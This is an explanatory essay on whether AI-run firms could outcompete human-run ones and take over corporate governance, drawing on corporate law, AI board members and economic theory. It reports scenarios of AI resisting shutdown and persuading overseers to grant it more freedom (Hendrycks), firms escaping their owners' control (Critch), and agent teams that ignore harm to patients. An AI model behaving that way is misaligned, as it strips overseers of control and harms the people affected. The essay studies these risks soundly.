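# Could algorithmically run firms outcompete human-run firms and take control of corporate governance?

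## What is an algorithmically run firm, and what would it mean for machines to control one?

An algorithmically run firm is a company in which software makes the management decisions, such as what to sell, what to charge, whom to hire and where to spend. It may have human owners, directors and workers, or lack some or all of them. A firm can automate much of its work and still be human-run. Amazon, for example, uses about 750,000 robots to fulfil roughly three quarters of its orders, according to the consulting company BCG, but people manage it. A café in which a program sets the menu, orders the milk and draws up the staff rota is algorithmically run, even if people make the coffee.

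Some writers expect algorithmically run firms to earn more than firms run by people. Investors would then move their money to these firms, rivals would copy them, and machines would come to control business. The argument relies on market selection, the process by which better-performing firms grow while worse-performing firms shrink, change or close. Nobody would have to decide that machines should be in control, because market selection works through many separate choices by customers, lenders and investors.

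"Control" can mean several things in a company, and different people usually hold the different kinds.

### The parts of a company

Open Casebook's *Introduction*, a teaching text on US corporate law, describes a corporation as "nothing but an abstraction to which we assign rights and duties". Suppose a company called Pell Street Bicycles, Inc. buys old bicycles, repairs them and sells them online. The company itself, rather than the people behind it, rents the workshop, owns the tools, employs the mechanics and owes money to the bank. Lawyers say the company has legal personhood, meaning that it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, treat the phrase as a convenient label for a set of practical rules and see no reason to infer that a company is a person in any further sense. They find four other features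 in business corporations nearly everywhere: limited liability (shareholders can lose what they invested, but the company's creditors cannot take their other assets), transferable shares, management by a board, and ownership by the investors who supply the capital.

Three people own Pell Street. Ruth has 60% of the shares, Tomas 30% and Ines 10%. None of them works there. Gwen, the chief executive, runs the business for a salary.

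As shareholders, Ruth, Tomas and Ines make only a few major decisions, including who sits on the board of directors. If the founders had registered Pell Street in the US state of Delaware, the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* would require the board to manage the company or direct its management. Holders of a majority of the shares could normally remove any or all directors without giving a reason. Some major transactions would also need the shareholders' consent as well as the board's approval, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains. The directors appoint and dismiss Gwen, approve her plans and decide whether to pay out any profit. Gwen and the other officers (the legal term for senior managers) handle everything else, including nearly all of the company's daily business.

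These powers fall into two kinds. Operating control is the power to make day-to-day decisions about things like prices, purchases and hiring, and Gwen has it. Governing control is the power to appoint and remove managers, set strategy, and sell or dissolve the company. The directors exercise most of that power at Pell Street, but Ruth ultimately holds it because her 60% lets her replace them. A company like Apple, with millions of shareholders, may have nobody who can replace the directors alone. Its shareholders can vote them out together, but until they do, governing control rests largely with the board.

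Profits follow a different rule, under which shareholders have a right to whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. Economists call this the residual claim. Suppose Pell Street takes in $1,000,000 in a year and pays out $920,000 for old bicycles, parts, wages, rent, interest and tax. The mechanics, the landlord and the bank are owed fixed amounts. The remaining $80,000 belongs to the company. If the board distributes all of it, Ruth receives $48,000, Tomas $24,000 and Ines $8,000. If the board keeps it in the business, their shares should be worth more instead. In a bad year there is nothing to distribute, and the shareholders bear the loss first.

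The residual claim and governing control usually go together, since an ordinary share carries both a vote and a slice of the profit, but they can be separated. Tomas already has 30% of the profit and cannot choose a single director if Ruth votes against him. A company's charter can also create classes of shares with different rights to vote and to receive distributions, as Open Casebook notes. Ruth could sell most of her share of the profit to outside investors as non-voting stock and still choose the whole board. So knowing who receives a company's profits is not enough to tell whether a person or a piece of software governs it.

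Owners hand operating control to managers because nobody can write the instructions in advance, according to the standard explanation given in Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). If Ruth, an owner, ordered her manager Gwen to pay exactly $60 for every used bicycle, Gwen would overpay as soon as the market price fell. If Ruth told her to buy at the lowest price available, Gwen might end up with stolen bicycles or cracked frames. Owners therefore give managers discretion and accept the risk that they will use it badly or selfishly. Fagan adds that this discretion is less valuable wherever a machine can compute the right decision, because owners can then have the machine apply a detailed rule continuously. Unforeseen changes limit how far such rules can replace managers' discretion, and Fagan thinks this is why no corporation has yet eliminated it.

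### Four grades of automation

Software can have a larger or smaller role at Pell Street. The table lists four levels and shows who would hold the two kinds of control and who would receive the profits at each.

| Grade | Operating control | Governing control | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as adviser | Gwen, with the software's advice | The board and, behind it, Ruth | Ruth, Tomas and Ines |
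| 2. AI as manager | The software | The board and, behind it, Ruth | Ruth, Tomas and Ines |
| 3. AI as board in effect | The software | In law, the board and Ruth; in practice, the software | Ruth, Tomas and Ines |
| 4. No human owner | The software | The software | Nobody; the money stays in the company |

When AI is an adviser, Gwen asks a program what to charge for a ten-year-old touring bicycle, then sets the price she thinks best. Much current business use of AI works this way, and it does not make a firm algorithmically run.

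AI becomes the manager when Gwen retires and the board gives the software her job. The software sets the prices, orders the parts and tells the mechanics what to repair first, while the directors read a monthly report. Ruth and the board can still replace it with a competing product or a person. Small trial businesses have run on roughly these lines. In 2025, BCG described a more ambitious version, the "AI-only firm", a company with no employees in which a network of AI agents under an AI chief executive does all the work. BCG wrote that no such firm existed yet, and expected human founders to define the mission, sign the documents and carry the legal duties. But the AI chief executive would also set the overall strategy, which is part of governing control. Whether the AI was the firm's manager or in effect its board would depend on how closely the founders questioned that strategy.

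Software could take over the board's role at Pell Street without any change to the company's papers. Suppose the software proposes that the company close its workshop and sell only parts. The directors cannot follow the analysis, which draws on more data than they could read in a year, and the company lost money the last two times they overruled the software. So they vote yes, as they have on every proposal for three years. They still have formal authority, which is the legal right to decide, but the software has real authority because its output determines what they decide. Ruth still receives her dividend, which may well be larger than before.

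It is hard to say exactly where a board crosses that line. Directors who approve forty proposals in a row may have stopped governing, or the proposals may all have been good, so the number of approvals doesn't settle the question. A better test is whether, if the directors disliked the next proposal, they could work out what was wrong with it, refuse it, and replace the manager without the company failing.

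A company with no human owner is harder to picture. Its chain of ownership has to end without reaching a person. If another company held Pell Street's shares, a person might still own it indirectly, since people often hold businesses through a chain of corporations. Fagan's example of an automated newsletter comes close to an ownerless firm. A program collects articles from the web, arranges them into an email, sends it to subscribers and takes their payments. If the record of who owned the newsletter disappeared, the program would keep publishing and collecting money. Fagan also discusses a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which AI agents create further agents that no human asked for, and the new agents earn money, pay for their own servers and invest in their own improvement.

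The newsletter is strictly a business whose owner nobody can identify, which is not quite the same as a business without one. Fagan allows that hidden owners might go on taking the profits through anonymous payment systems. If there really were no owner, the surplus could go only where the software sent it, for instance into server fees, better software or a second newsletter. (Whether any country's law would permit such a company is a separate question.)

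The claim that machines could take control of corporate governance is about AI going from managing a firm to acting, in effect, as its board, and then to firms with no human owner. If every company in the world replaced its Gwen with software and changed nothing else, machines would have operating control everywhere, but Ruth and her counterparts could still dismiss them.

### AI systems with executive titles and board seats

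Several companies have already announced AI executives and directors. *Development of Management Systems Using Artificial Intelligence Systems and Machine Learning Methods* (Romanova, 2025) lists examples including Tang Yu, chief executive of the Chinese company Fujian NetDragon Websoft; Mika, a humanoid robot with the same title at the Polish company Dictador; and Alicia T, a system that the IT company Tieto made a top manager. Romanova takes such appointments as signs of a shift from software that supports decisions to software that manages them. The list is good evidence that companies give AI systems these titles, but much weaker evidence of a shift in power, because a title does not show who could overrule the system or who signed the contracts.

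The earliest case on the list has the same problem. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board to assess biotechnology investments. Citing a 2017 article in *Nikkei Asia*, Bana and Julka (2026) write in *The rise of AI board members* that VITAL earned actual voting rights on investment decisions. Even if that is right, a vote on which start-ups to back gives far less control than the power to dismiss the firm's managers or wind up the firm.

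The role of Aiden Insight is clearer. The AI system advises the board of International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment group in Abu Dhabi. IHC created a post for it in February 2024, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office described as a non-voting board observer. According to IHC, the system analysed decades of business data, financial reports and market trends for the directors at the system's first board meeting, on 6 May 2024.

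Kazakhstan has gone further, at least formally. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, holds many of the country's largest oil, mining, transport and energy companies. In September 2025 the government, which is the fund's only shareholder, elected an AI system named SKAI to the fund's board. Samruk-Kazyna's public announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), described SKAI as a "digital independent member" with voting rights, built on a Kazakh language model and able to analyse the board's decisions back to 2008. Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, reported that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial decisions. A human director with those rights would share in governing control.

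In practice, SKAI's role looks much smaller. It took part in six of the seven board meetings open to it in 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report. The chapter describes the board using AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations, which is an adviser's work. SKAI had one vote on a board of eight, and the attendance figures don't show whether that vote ever changed an outcome. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko also pointed out to Fergana News that people would write SKAI's prompts, the instructions that frame each question for the system.

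People also have to cast SKAI's vote. Of the board's 21 meetings in 2025, 16 were absentee meetings, in which members vote by ballot without gathering, and SKAI cannot sign a ballot. According to Unicase Law Firm's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025), a note for investors, human operators must upload the documents, configure the system's participation and sign on its behalf. Kazakh company law also reserves board seats for natural persons, and Unicase advised investors to seek written protection in case someone challenged decisions in which SKAI had taken part.

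The government kept governing control of the fund throughout. HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft share-listing document for a railway company the fund owns, lists SKAI as an "additional member on a pilot basis". According to the same document, the government approves the fund's strategy, sets its dividend policy, and can appoint directors and end their terms early.

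## How does the argument get from better performance to machine control?

Kazakhstan's government chose to put SKAI on a board and can remove it again. The argument that machines will come to control companies does not rely on decisions of that kind. Its supporters put it in different ways, but most versions share four premises and a conclusion:

1. Firms that software runs perform better than firms that people run.
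2. Customers and capital move to the firms that perform better.
3. The remaining firms must hand their own management to software, or they shrink.
4. People who can overrule the software lower a firm's returns, so firms that keep such people lose ground to firms that do not.
5. Control of business therefore passes to machines, although nobody chose this outcome.

The claims about performance, capital and imitation are economic. Someone with enough data on costs, prices and market shares could test them, and a reader could accept them all and still think Ruth's position at Pell Street Bicycles is perfectly safe. The claim about overruling connects them to the conclusion, which is about power, by moving from what human intervention costs the firm to who can still intervene.

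That connecting claim doesn't follow from the claim that software performs better. Suppose software buys bicycles for Pell Street more cheaply than Gwen did. If she has to approve each purchase, a bargain listed at two in the morning may sell before she wakes up. But she may also spot a stolen bicycle that the software missed, so the software could do better with her checking its purchases than without her.

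Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, accepts that mixed groups of humans and AIs may do best for a while, since varied groups often make better decisions. He expects this advantage to end once AIs are better at every kind of thinking, and compares the mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. The comparison works only if humans have nothing to add, which is a much stronger assumption than the claim that software can manage a firm well.

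The argument also depends on whose intervention puts the firm at a disadvantage. If only Gwen's does, competition gives software operating control, but Ruth and the board keep the powers they had. Software gains governing control only if the board's intervention is a disadvantage too. For example, the directors might take two weeks to approve the lease on a second workshop, while a rival's software signs for the building that afternoon. Supporters of the argument rarely separate these two cases.

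### Replacement and adoption

Machine-run firms could grow faster than human-run firms and take their customers (the replacement route). Existing firms could also hand management to AI because their rivals have done so (the adoption route).

*What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, mostly describes AIs replacing people. Patel imagines companies in which AIs fill every job, from engineer to chief executive, at a time when AIs can do nearly anything a person can. Most of the advantages he lists come from the ease of copying software, and the most important for market selection is the ability to copy a whole firm. Patel draws on the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that excellent companies can't clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, whom nobody can duplicate. An automated firm consists largely of software, so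 its owners could start a hundred copies in a hundred industries and use the most successful as templates for more. Patel expects such firms to be "selected-for at unprecedented speed".

Patel is 25% confident that the essay "roughly describes how firms of AGIs will actually work". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AIs with roughly the full range of human abilities.) That figure applies to his whole picture of the automated firm, not to the chance that machines take control of business. He also raises a worry about control, which he leaves open. Copies of one AI would no longer work at cross purposes inside the firm, as employees and managers now do, but the conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the AI managers would know everything about the company and the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

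*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models replacement mathematically. People and machines in the model have different mixtures of abilities and sort themselves into competing firms. As AI gets better at particular tasks, firms may at first become smaller, because a human manager can do more with AI agents. But the difficulty of coordinating people has always limited how large a firm can usefully grow, and AI agents may be able to coordinate directly with one another. Once that ability passes a threshold, a giant AI firm can suddenly emerge in the model. If that is right, a period in which AI mainly helps small human-run companies would be poor evidence against replacement later.

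Management by software can spread through a market without any machine-run firm displacing a human-run one. Imagine that Pell Street and two rivals each have a third of the local market. One rival gives its manager's job to software and cuts prices by 5%. Pell Street and the other firm do the same within a month, before many customers have switched. A year later, each firm still has the same name, owners and market share. Profits may be no higher than before, because the firms passed the savings on to customers through lower prices. Software would have operating control of all three firms, but a researcher looking for AI-run firms that had driven out human-run ones would find none.

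*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) contains a model with a similar structure. Its firms are all alike, so none has a lead over the others, and each decides how far to automate. Each firm counts its own savings but not the spending lost when they all cut jobs. They automate more than is good for them collectively, yet the paper concludes that "No firm can afford to be the one that holds back." The trap is worst in fragmented industries, where no company dominates. The paper is about jobs, not corporate governance, but if its reasoning carries over to management, human managers should survive longest where competition is weakest.

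Firms could start adopting the software before it is better than the people it replaces. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, stresses that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. A board that expects its rivals to automate has a reason to move early, and those rivals will see its move as confirmation that their competitors are automating.

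*Looking back from 2041*, a scenario posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as "A brief history of the automated corporation", describes how companies might come to adopt AI. It is written as a history from the future, and its author says it is not a prediction. In the late 2020s workers consult AI more and more, and managers rebuild their companies' routines around the tasks that automate well. In the 2030s managers start using AI to decide what to automate next. People monitor the automated routines until most of the monitoring is automated too. The first companies with no human workers appear in 2032, but they are mostly gimmicks that do not do especially well. The firms that matter are ordinary ones with a human board, some human employees and effectively no humans in between. Many companies that are slow to adopt AI go out of business in the middle and late 2030s because they cannot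 match their competitors' prices.

By 2041 in this story, all but two small countries still require human directors, but the directors increasingly have AI systems do much or all of their work. Most new companies are "essentially AI-run", though only a tiny fraction of all companies have no human control even in theory. In the terms used for Pell Street, business has moved a long way towards having AI as the board in effect, but has barely begun to do without human owners. The story is not a catastrophe. On average, its automated firms cause less of the kind of harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run firms they replaced, although some systematically break the law.

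### Why firms would stop overruling the software

Neither route alone removes people from corporate boards. The argument also depends on human intervention becoming so harmful to firms that they cannot sustain it, and its supporters give several accounts of how this might happen.

Hendrycks describes companies gradually loosening their control over AI. At first people check the AI's output carefully. After months or years without a correction, the company drops the checks to save money. Next, the instructions become vaguer. A firm whose AI has spent a year writing good advertisements from detailed descriptions finds it more efficient to ask for a new campaign based on what worked before. Open-ended tasks need wider powers, so the company gives the AI access to bank accounts, authority over other AIs and the right to hire and fire. Each step could look sensible to the person approving it.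 Hendrycks expects companies that resist to be outcompeted.

Hendrycks then argues that natural selection will act on AI designs. The biologist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems will meet all three, Hendrycks argues, because they will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will base new systems on old ones, and some systems will win more users than others.

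Patel describes selection among whole firms, whereas Hendrycks describes selection among the AI systems inside them. A company with a weaker system can survive by adopting a better one. Hendrycks uses "fitness" to mean how widely a design spreads, which need not match how much money it makes for its users. A system may spread because it is useful, because it merely appears useful, or because a company has built so much around it that removing it would be disruptive. In the last two cases, firms could hand over control without becoming more profitable, so part of the argument could hold even if the claim about better performance were false. Still, a company stuck with such a system ought to lose business to a competitor with a better one, unless its competitors are stuck too.

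In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies have served people fairly well largely because economies have depended on them. About 60% of US national income goes to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of the same total. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, which removes one of the links between what is produced and what people want.

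Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms to cede control to AI. A company that insists on strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against one that doesn't, because the AI's decisions would be faster and better. Investors would have reason to prefer businesses that can expand without hiring, since employing people brings minimum wages, safety rules and social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. Companies and individuals would also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace. If people stopped training as managers, boards would eventually have little to contribute, which could make human oversight a greater disadvantage.

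In the milder of the two outcomes they describe, relative disempowerment, people may stay rich through shares or government payments as the economy grows quickly, but they have less and less say in what it does. In the more extreme outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities.

The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, and nobody in the debate has yet estimated how much a human veto costs a large company. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend unsupervised. Both numbers would help distinguish a board that has lost control from one that delegates a lot but still monitors the results.

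*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar but conditional conclusion. It describes an economy in which people set the goals, machines do the work, and a shrinking group of overstretched people is responsible for the results. The paper regards this arrangement as unstable. Firms keep the gains from automation while other people bear the risk of rare disasters, so the market drifts towards a "Hollow Economy", with a lot of measured activity and little human control. This happens only if there is no shared way to verify what machines have done and no proper price on liability. If Pell Street had to pay in full for every stolen bicycle its software bought, keeping Gwen as a check might raise its returns.

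### Do the machines need aims of their own?

The argument's main proponents disagree most about what the machines have to be like. The disagreement is clearest in the "production web" scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) by the AI researcher Andrew Critch.

The story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flow, work and personal relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate nearly all of their work by letting it direct their staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry. The most automated companies negotiate faster and begin trading heavily with one another in materials, construction, property and utilities. Soon they can operate without any input from companies outside the group. They replace their human workers, giving them generous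 retirement packages, and flood the market with cheap goods. Their directors, "concerned and overwhelmed", can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. In the end the companies use up resources that people need to live.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In some, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate and keep up instead of being bypassed. In a faster version, the firms are software organisations that trade in a digital currency. He calls this kind of process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it tends towards the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The group still arrives if different people lead at different times or someone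 wanders off and has to catch up. In business, Critch thinks competitive pressure keeps pushing the process towards the same result, so stopping one company or fixing one AI system would not be enough to prevent it.

The argument does not require any machine to plot against people. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that includes the production web among its scenarios, say that systemic risks in general don't require any single AI to behave badly. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that no power grab is necessary, and that people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its instructions specified. *Looking back from 2041* assumes even less about the machines. Most of its automation runs on specialised systems that companies call up briefly for one task, and nothing in an ordinary firm resembles a machine with long-term plans.

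Hendrycks also relies on the claim that selection favours AI systems that behave selfishly, by which he means that they spread themselves at others' expense. They need not intend to do so, just as a liver fluke has no plan when it drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. A system that tends to preserve itself may persuade its overseers that an off switch is a needless liability, and one that tends to gain power may persuade them to give it more freedom. On this account, people who wanted their authority back would meet resistance.

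It is less clear what "machine control" means if the software does nothing like resist dismissal. If Pell Street's software has no aims, Ruth can dismiss it whenever she likes, and only the expense deters her. It would be more accurate to say that competition had narrowed her choices than that a machine had taken them. She might notice little difference in practice, but the remedies would differ. A rule that bound all her competitors equally could give her back her freedom, but a system that resisted dismissal would still be there after the rule passed.

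Critch's scenario falls somewhere between these positions. If every firm's software faithfully served its shareholders, the firms could be just as automated and quick, but they would still hand over the profits or stop poisoning the water when their owners told them to. This doesn't happen in the scenario because the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", tuned in the early days to produce good business results. The scenario therefore doesn't require anyone to build a power-seeking machine, but it does require that the software's objectives differ at least slightly from the owners' and that the owners fail to correct the difference in time.

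The forum post *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes a scenario in which everyone with money tells an AI to earn the highest possible return. The agents whose returns compound fastest absorb the others, until one conglomerate may own everything worth owning. AI manages all of it, but the shareholders are still human, some with enormous stakes and others with almost nothing. Even with the economic premises taken about as far as they will go, the result is extreme inequality among human owners.

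The replacement route could also weaken the pressure to remove humans. A conglomerate with no competitors could allow as much human intervention as its shareholders wanted, because no rival could take its customers. Patel doubts that one firm would eliminate all its competitors. He expects much larger firms, but thinks the decisions of a company that grows too big may drift from real conditions without profits and losses to correct them.

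### The links that critics attack

Critics have an objection to nearly every step:

- Software might perform better at many of a manager's tasks and still run a whole company worse than a person would, or do best with a person checking it.
- Customers and investors might move to better firms too slowly, or for too many other reasons, for small advantages in performance to decide who survives.
- Owners might simply pay for the right to intervene. If the board's vetoes cost Pell Street $8,000 of its $80,000 profit, Ruth's share of the loss is $4,800 a year, and she may think that a fair price for staying in charge. The argument needs a competitor to turn that cost into a threat to the company's survival.
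- Control over management might never become control over owners. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, fears ruthless "algorithmic corporations" that exploit workers and manipulate prices, but he expects them to put shareholder value first. That would be a victory for shareholders.
- The law might continue to require human directors and owners, and courts might hold those people to their duties.
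- People might notice what was happening and stop it. Davis thinks governments already have the tools. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, answers the fear of disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that politics could prevent machine control. They argue that companies that grow rich from AI will use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Jedlička replies that every feedback in their account pushes in the same direction. Society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition" in their account, but past technologies have provoked organised resistance and sometimes changed course because of it.

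## Why might a machine-run firm do better or worse than a human-run one?

Machine-run firms can take customers and capital from other firms only if they are better at business. Their advantage has to come from something a company can do with software in charge but cannot do with people in charge who use software, because Pell Street could buy the same software and give it to Gwen. Two older ideas in economics help in judging whether such an advantage exists. One explains why firms exist and what stops them growing, and the other measures what it costs owners to have somebody else run their business.

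### Why firms exist, and what a manager costs

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist when prices can already coordinate work. Pell Street could hire a mechanic separately for every bicycle and agree a fee each time. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because people have to find out the going price and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces these contracts with one, under which a worker agrees to follow a manager's directions within limits. The firm grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying on the market or leaving the job to another firm.

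Coase thought firms reach that point because management gets harder as they grow. Organising costs rise, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment, especially when the work is varied or spread over many places. Better management techniques should therefore produce larger firms. But Coase noted in a footnote that the telephone made it easier both to run a distant branch and to deal with a distant supplier. If it cut the cost of using the market more than the cost of organising work inside the firm, firms would shrink. AI could also make firms either larger or smaller. Software able to manage fifty workshops might be just as good at finding and bargaining with fifty independent ones, in which case Pell Street might keep only its brand and website.

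*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) examines the cost of having a manager. When one person hires another and gives them some power to decide, the two are likely to want slightly different things. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the owner spends on monitoring, what the manager spends on guarantees of good conduct (bonding), and the loss that remains because the manager's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the owner.

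Suppose Pell Street pays an accountant $5,000 a year to check Gwen's books. Gwen pays $1,000 for a policy that would compensate the company if she stole from it. Because she loves racing, she also keeps a line of racing bicycles that loses $9,000 a year. These agency costs total $15,000, in a business that makes $80,000. Jensen and Meckling point out that the same problem occurs at every level of management, so a large company has it many times.

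### Copying, pooling and speed

Hiring and training limit how fast a company can grow. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel argues that this limit disappears once software can do the jobs, because another worker then costs only the computing power it runs on. He imagines Google with a million copies of its best engineers. A company could also copy a team that worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects at once.

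*Transformative AI and Firms* (Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, 2025) describes the same change as turning scarce talent into something with a high fixed cost and almost no cost for each extra unit. If it costs $100,000 to train a program to value used bicycles as well as Gwen does, and $2,000 a year to run each copy, then in the first year a company with one shop pays $102,000, while a company with fifty pays $4,000 per shop.

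Copying also lets a company transfer skills that nobody can put into words, which are slow to pass between people. Chatterji and colleagues retell how engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita set out in 1985 to build a home bread-making machine. The dough kept baking unevenly, and X-rays of the loaves didn't help. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to a hotel baker for months, and she and the engineers then needed another year to make the machine reproduce the way the baker twisted and stretched the dough. Trained software also has skills that nobody can spell out, but a company can transfer them by copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

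Patel wants to go further, with a central AI that sends out specialised copies and then absorbs what each has learned. This is harder than giving one copy's skills to a thousand others, which is ordinary file copying. Combining what a thousand copies have learned separately, without losing or garbling any of it, is a research problem. Patel suggests ways it might work, from written summaries to direct edits of the weights.

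In Patel's scenario, a central AI would also manage the firm. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sees filtered reports from a company of about 200,000 people, whereas Patel's "mega-Sundar" would draw on every customer conversation and engineering decision. Copies of it would replace Google's 30,000 middle managers. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for mega-Sundar alone. If this arrangement worked, it would remove much of what Coase thought stopped firms growing.

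Then there is speed. Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, describe a system that could test a hundred small price changes an hour, see how customers respond and adjust again. Each round produces more data, which should improve the next one, and a rival that bought the same software would still lack those records. Their real example is Swan AI, an Israeli start-up whose agents find potential customers for other businesses, write to them and book meetings. Its three founders aim to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. (That was a target they announced in 2025, not a result.)

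Some of these advantages would shrink as more firms gained them. Bohnsack and de Wet note that if every company's system can respond to a competitor's move within seconds, a lead becomes harder to keep. Similarly, Chatterji and colleagues point out that if all firms can use the same AI, the differences between them have to come from something else, such as their internal data or how well they reorganise around the technology.

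### Can a central manager know enough?

The classic argument against a mega-Sundar comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). The paper is about planning whole economies, but its reasoning applies to any large organisation. Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling empty space on half-loaded steamers. Such knowledge is scattered among many people and goes out of date quickly. It also gets lost in statistics, which lump together things that differ in important ways.

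At Pell Street, a mechanic may have noticed that one supplier's steel frames rust early and that a regular customer will pay extra for a dynamo light. Head office would see "14 steel frames, average price $210". Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs about the rest of the world from prices. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know that tin has become more expensive, but not why.

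Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this case by turning local know-how into data that a company can send to the centre, and by greatly increasing how much the centre can process.

In one model, a firm has a headquarters and several local managers, as a café chain does, and ownership affects how hard people try. A manager who owns her café benefits from learning the neighbourhood's tastes even if she later falls out with the chain. If the chain owns the café, she would leave with nothing after a falling-out, so she has less reason to make the effort. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate their decisions.

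Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α be the share of that value, before any such multiplication, that she could earn without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is certain to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60%. But if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge, headquarters cannot get this gain by owning the cafés, so the managers should own them, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, this threshold applies again.

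Processing power enters through a second version of the condition. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, the requirement becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α still at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow five of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 2.5. If AI lets it follow all ten, a multiple of about 1.24 is enough.

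Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies scheduled when each shop should mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the co-founder, said, "We have removed the decision-making process from the store level." Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and its central category managers, not its store managers, decided what each store stocked.

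These cases are good evidence that information technology can move decisions to the centre, but people still made the decisions there. Debbi Fields, for example, took discretion away from her shop managers but kept her own. The headquarters in the model could be a person, a program or both, so the result applies more to Gwen's branch managers than to her board.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions under which decisions would stay spread out. People may remain better at reading faces, handling rare cases with little data behind them, and serving unusual tastes, though they expect this advantage to shrink. Even an economy run entirely by AI might decentralise, because messages take time (a rover on Mars cannot wait for instructions from Earth) and no set of instructions covers everything that could happen. Those decisions would go to local AIs, however, rather than to human managers.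 Only two of the conditions would keep people in charge even where machines decide just as well. Laws, professional licences or liability rules may require a person, or the public may want one, as it might for a judge or a therapist.

### Do copies pull in the same direction?

Patel expects that copies of one AI would never work against each other. If so, a large automated firm would avoid the agency costs that Jensen and Meckling found at every level of management.

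Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided up the work and eight coders each built one part. All nine ran on the same model and shared the same goals. The researchers tested five Anthropic models, running each arrangement about thirty times per model.

In one task the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would raise the average to $1,445. So the agents had to decide how far to favour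 patients over the budget. The researchers took the single agent's choice as the standard, on the grounds that it showed what the model would do when given the whole problem.

The teams favoured the budget much more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases that the team's program caught was 59 percentage points lower than for the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five points or less for the other two models. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A company could not have used one agent's behaviour, or the model's capability, to predict what a team of copies would do.

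To find out why, the researchers had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these less often than the single agent. Coders tended to stay within their assignments, and some that noticed a problem explained it away or left it to others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. Across all five models, the single agent led by an average of 24 points on the sepsis task, but by only 4 after the researchers adjusted for the three behaviours. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

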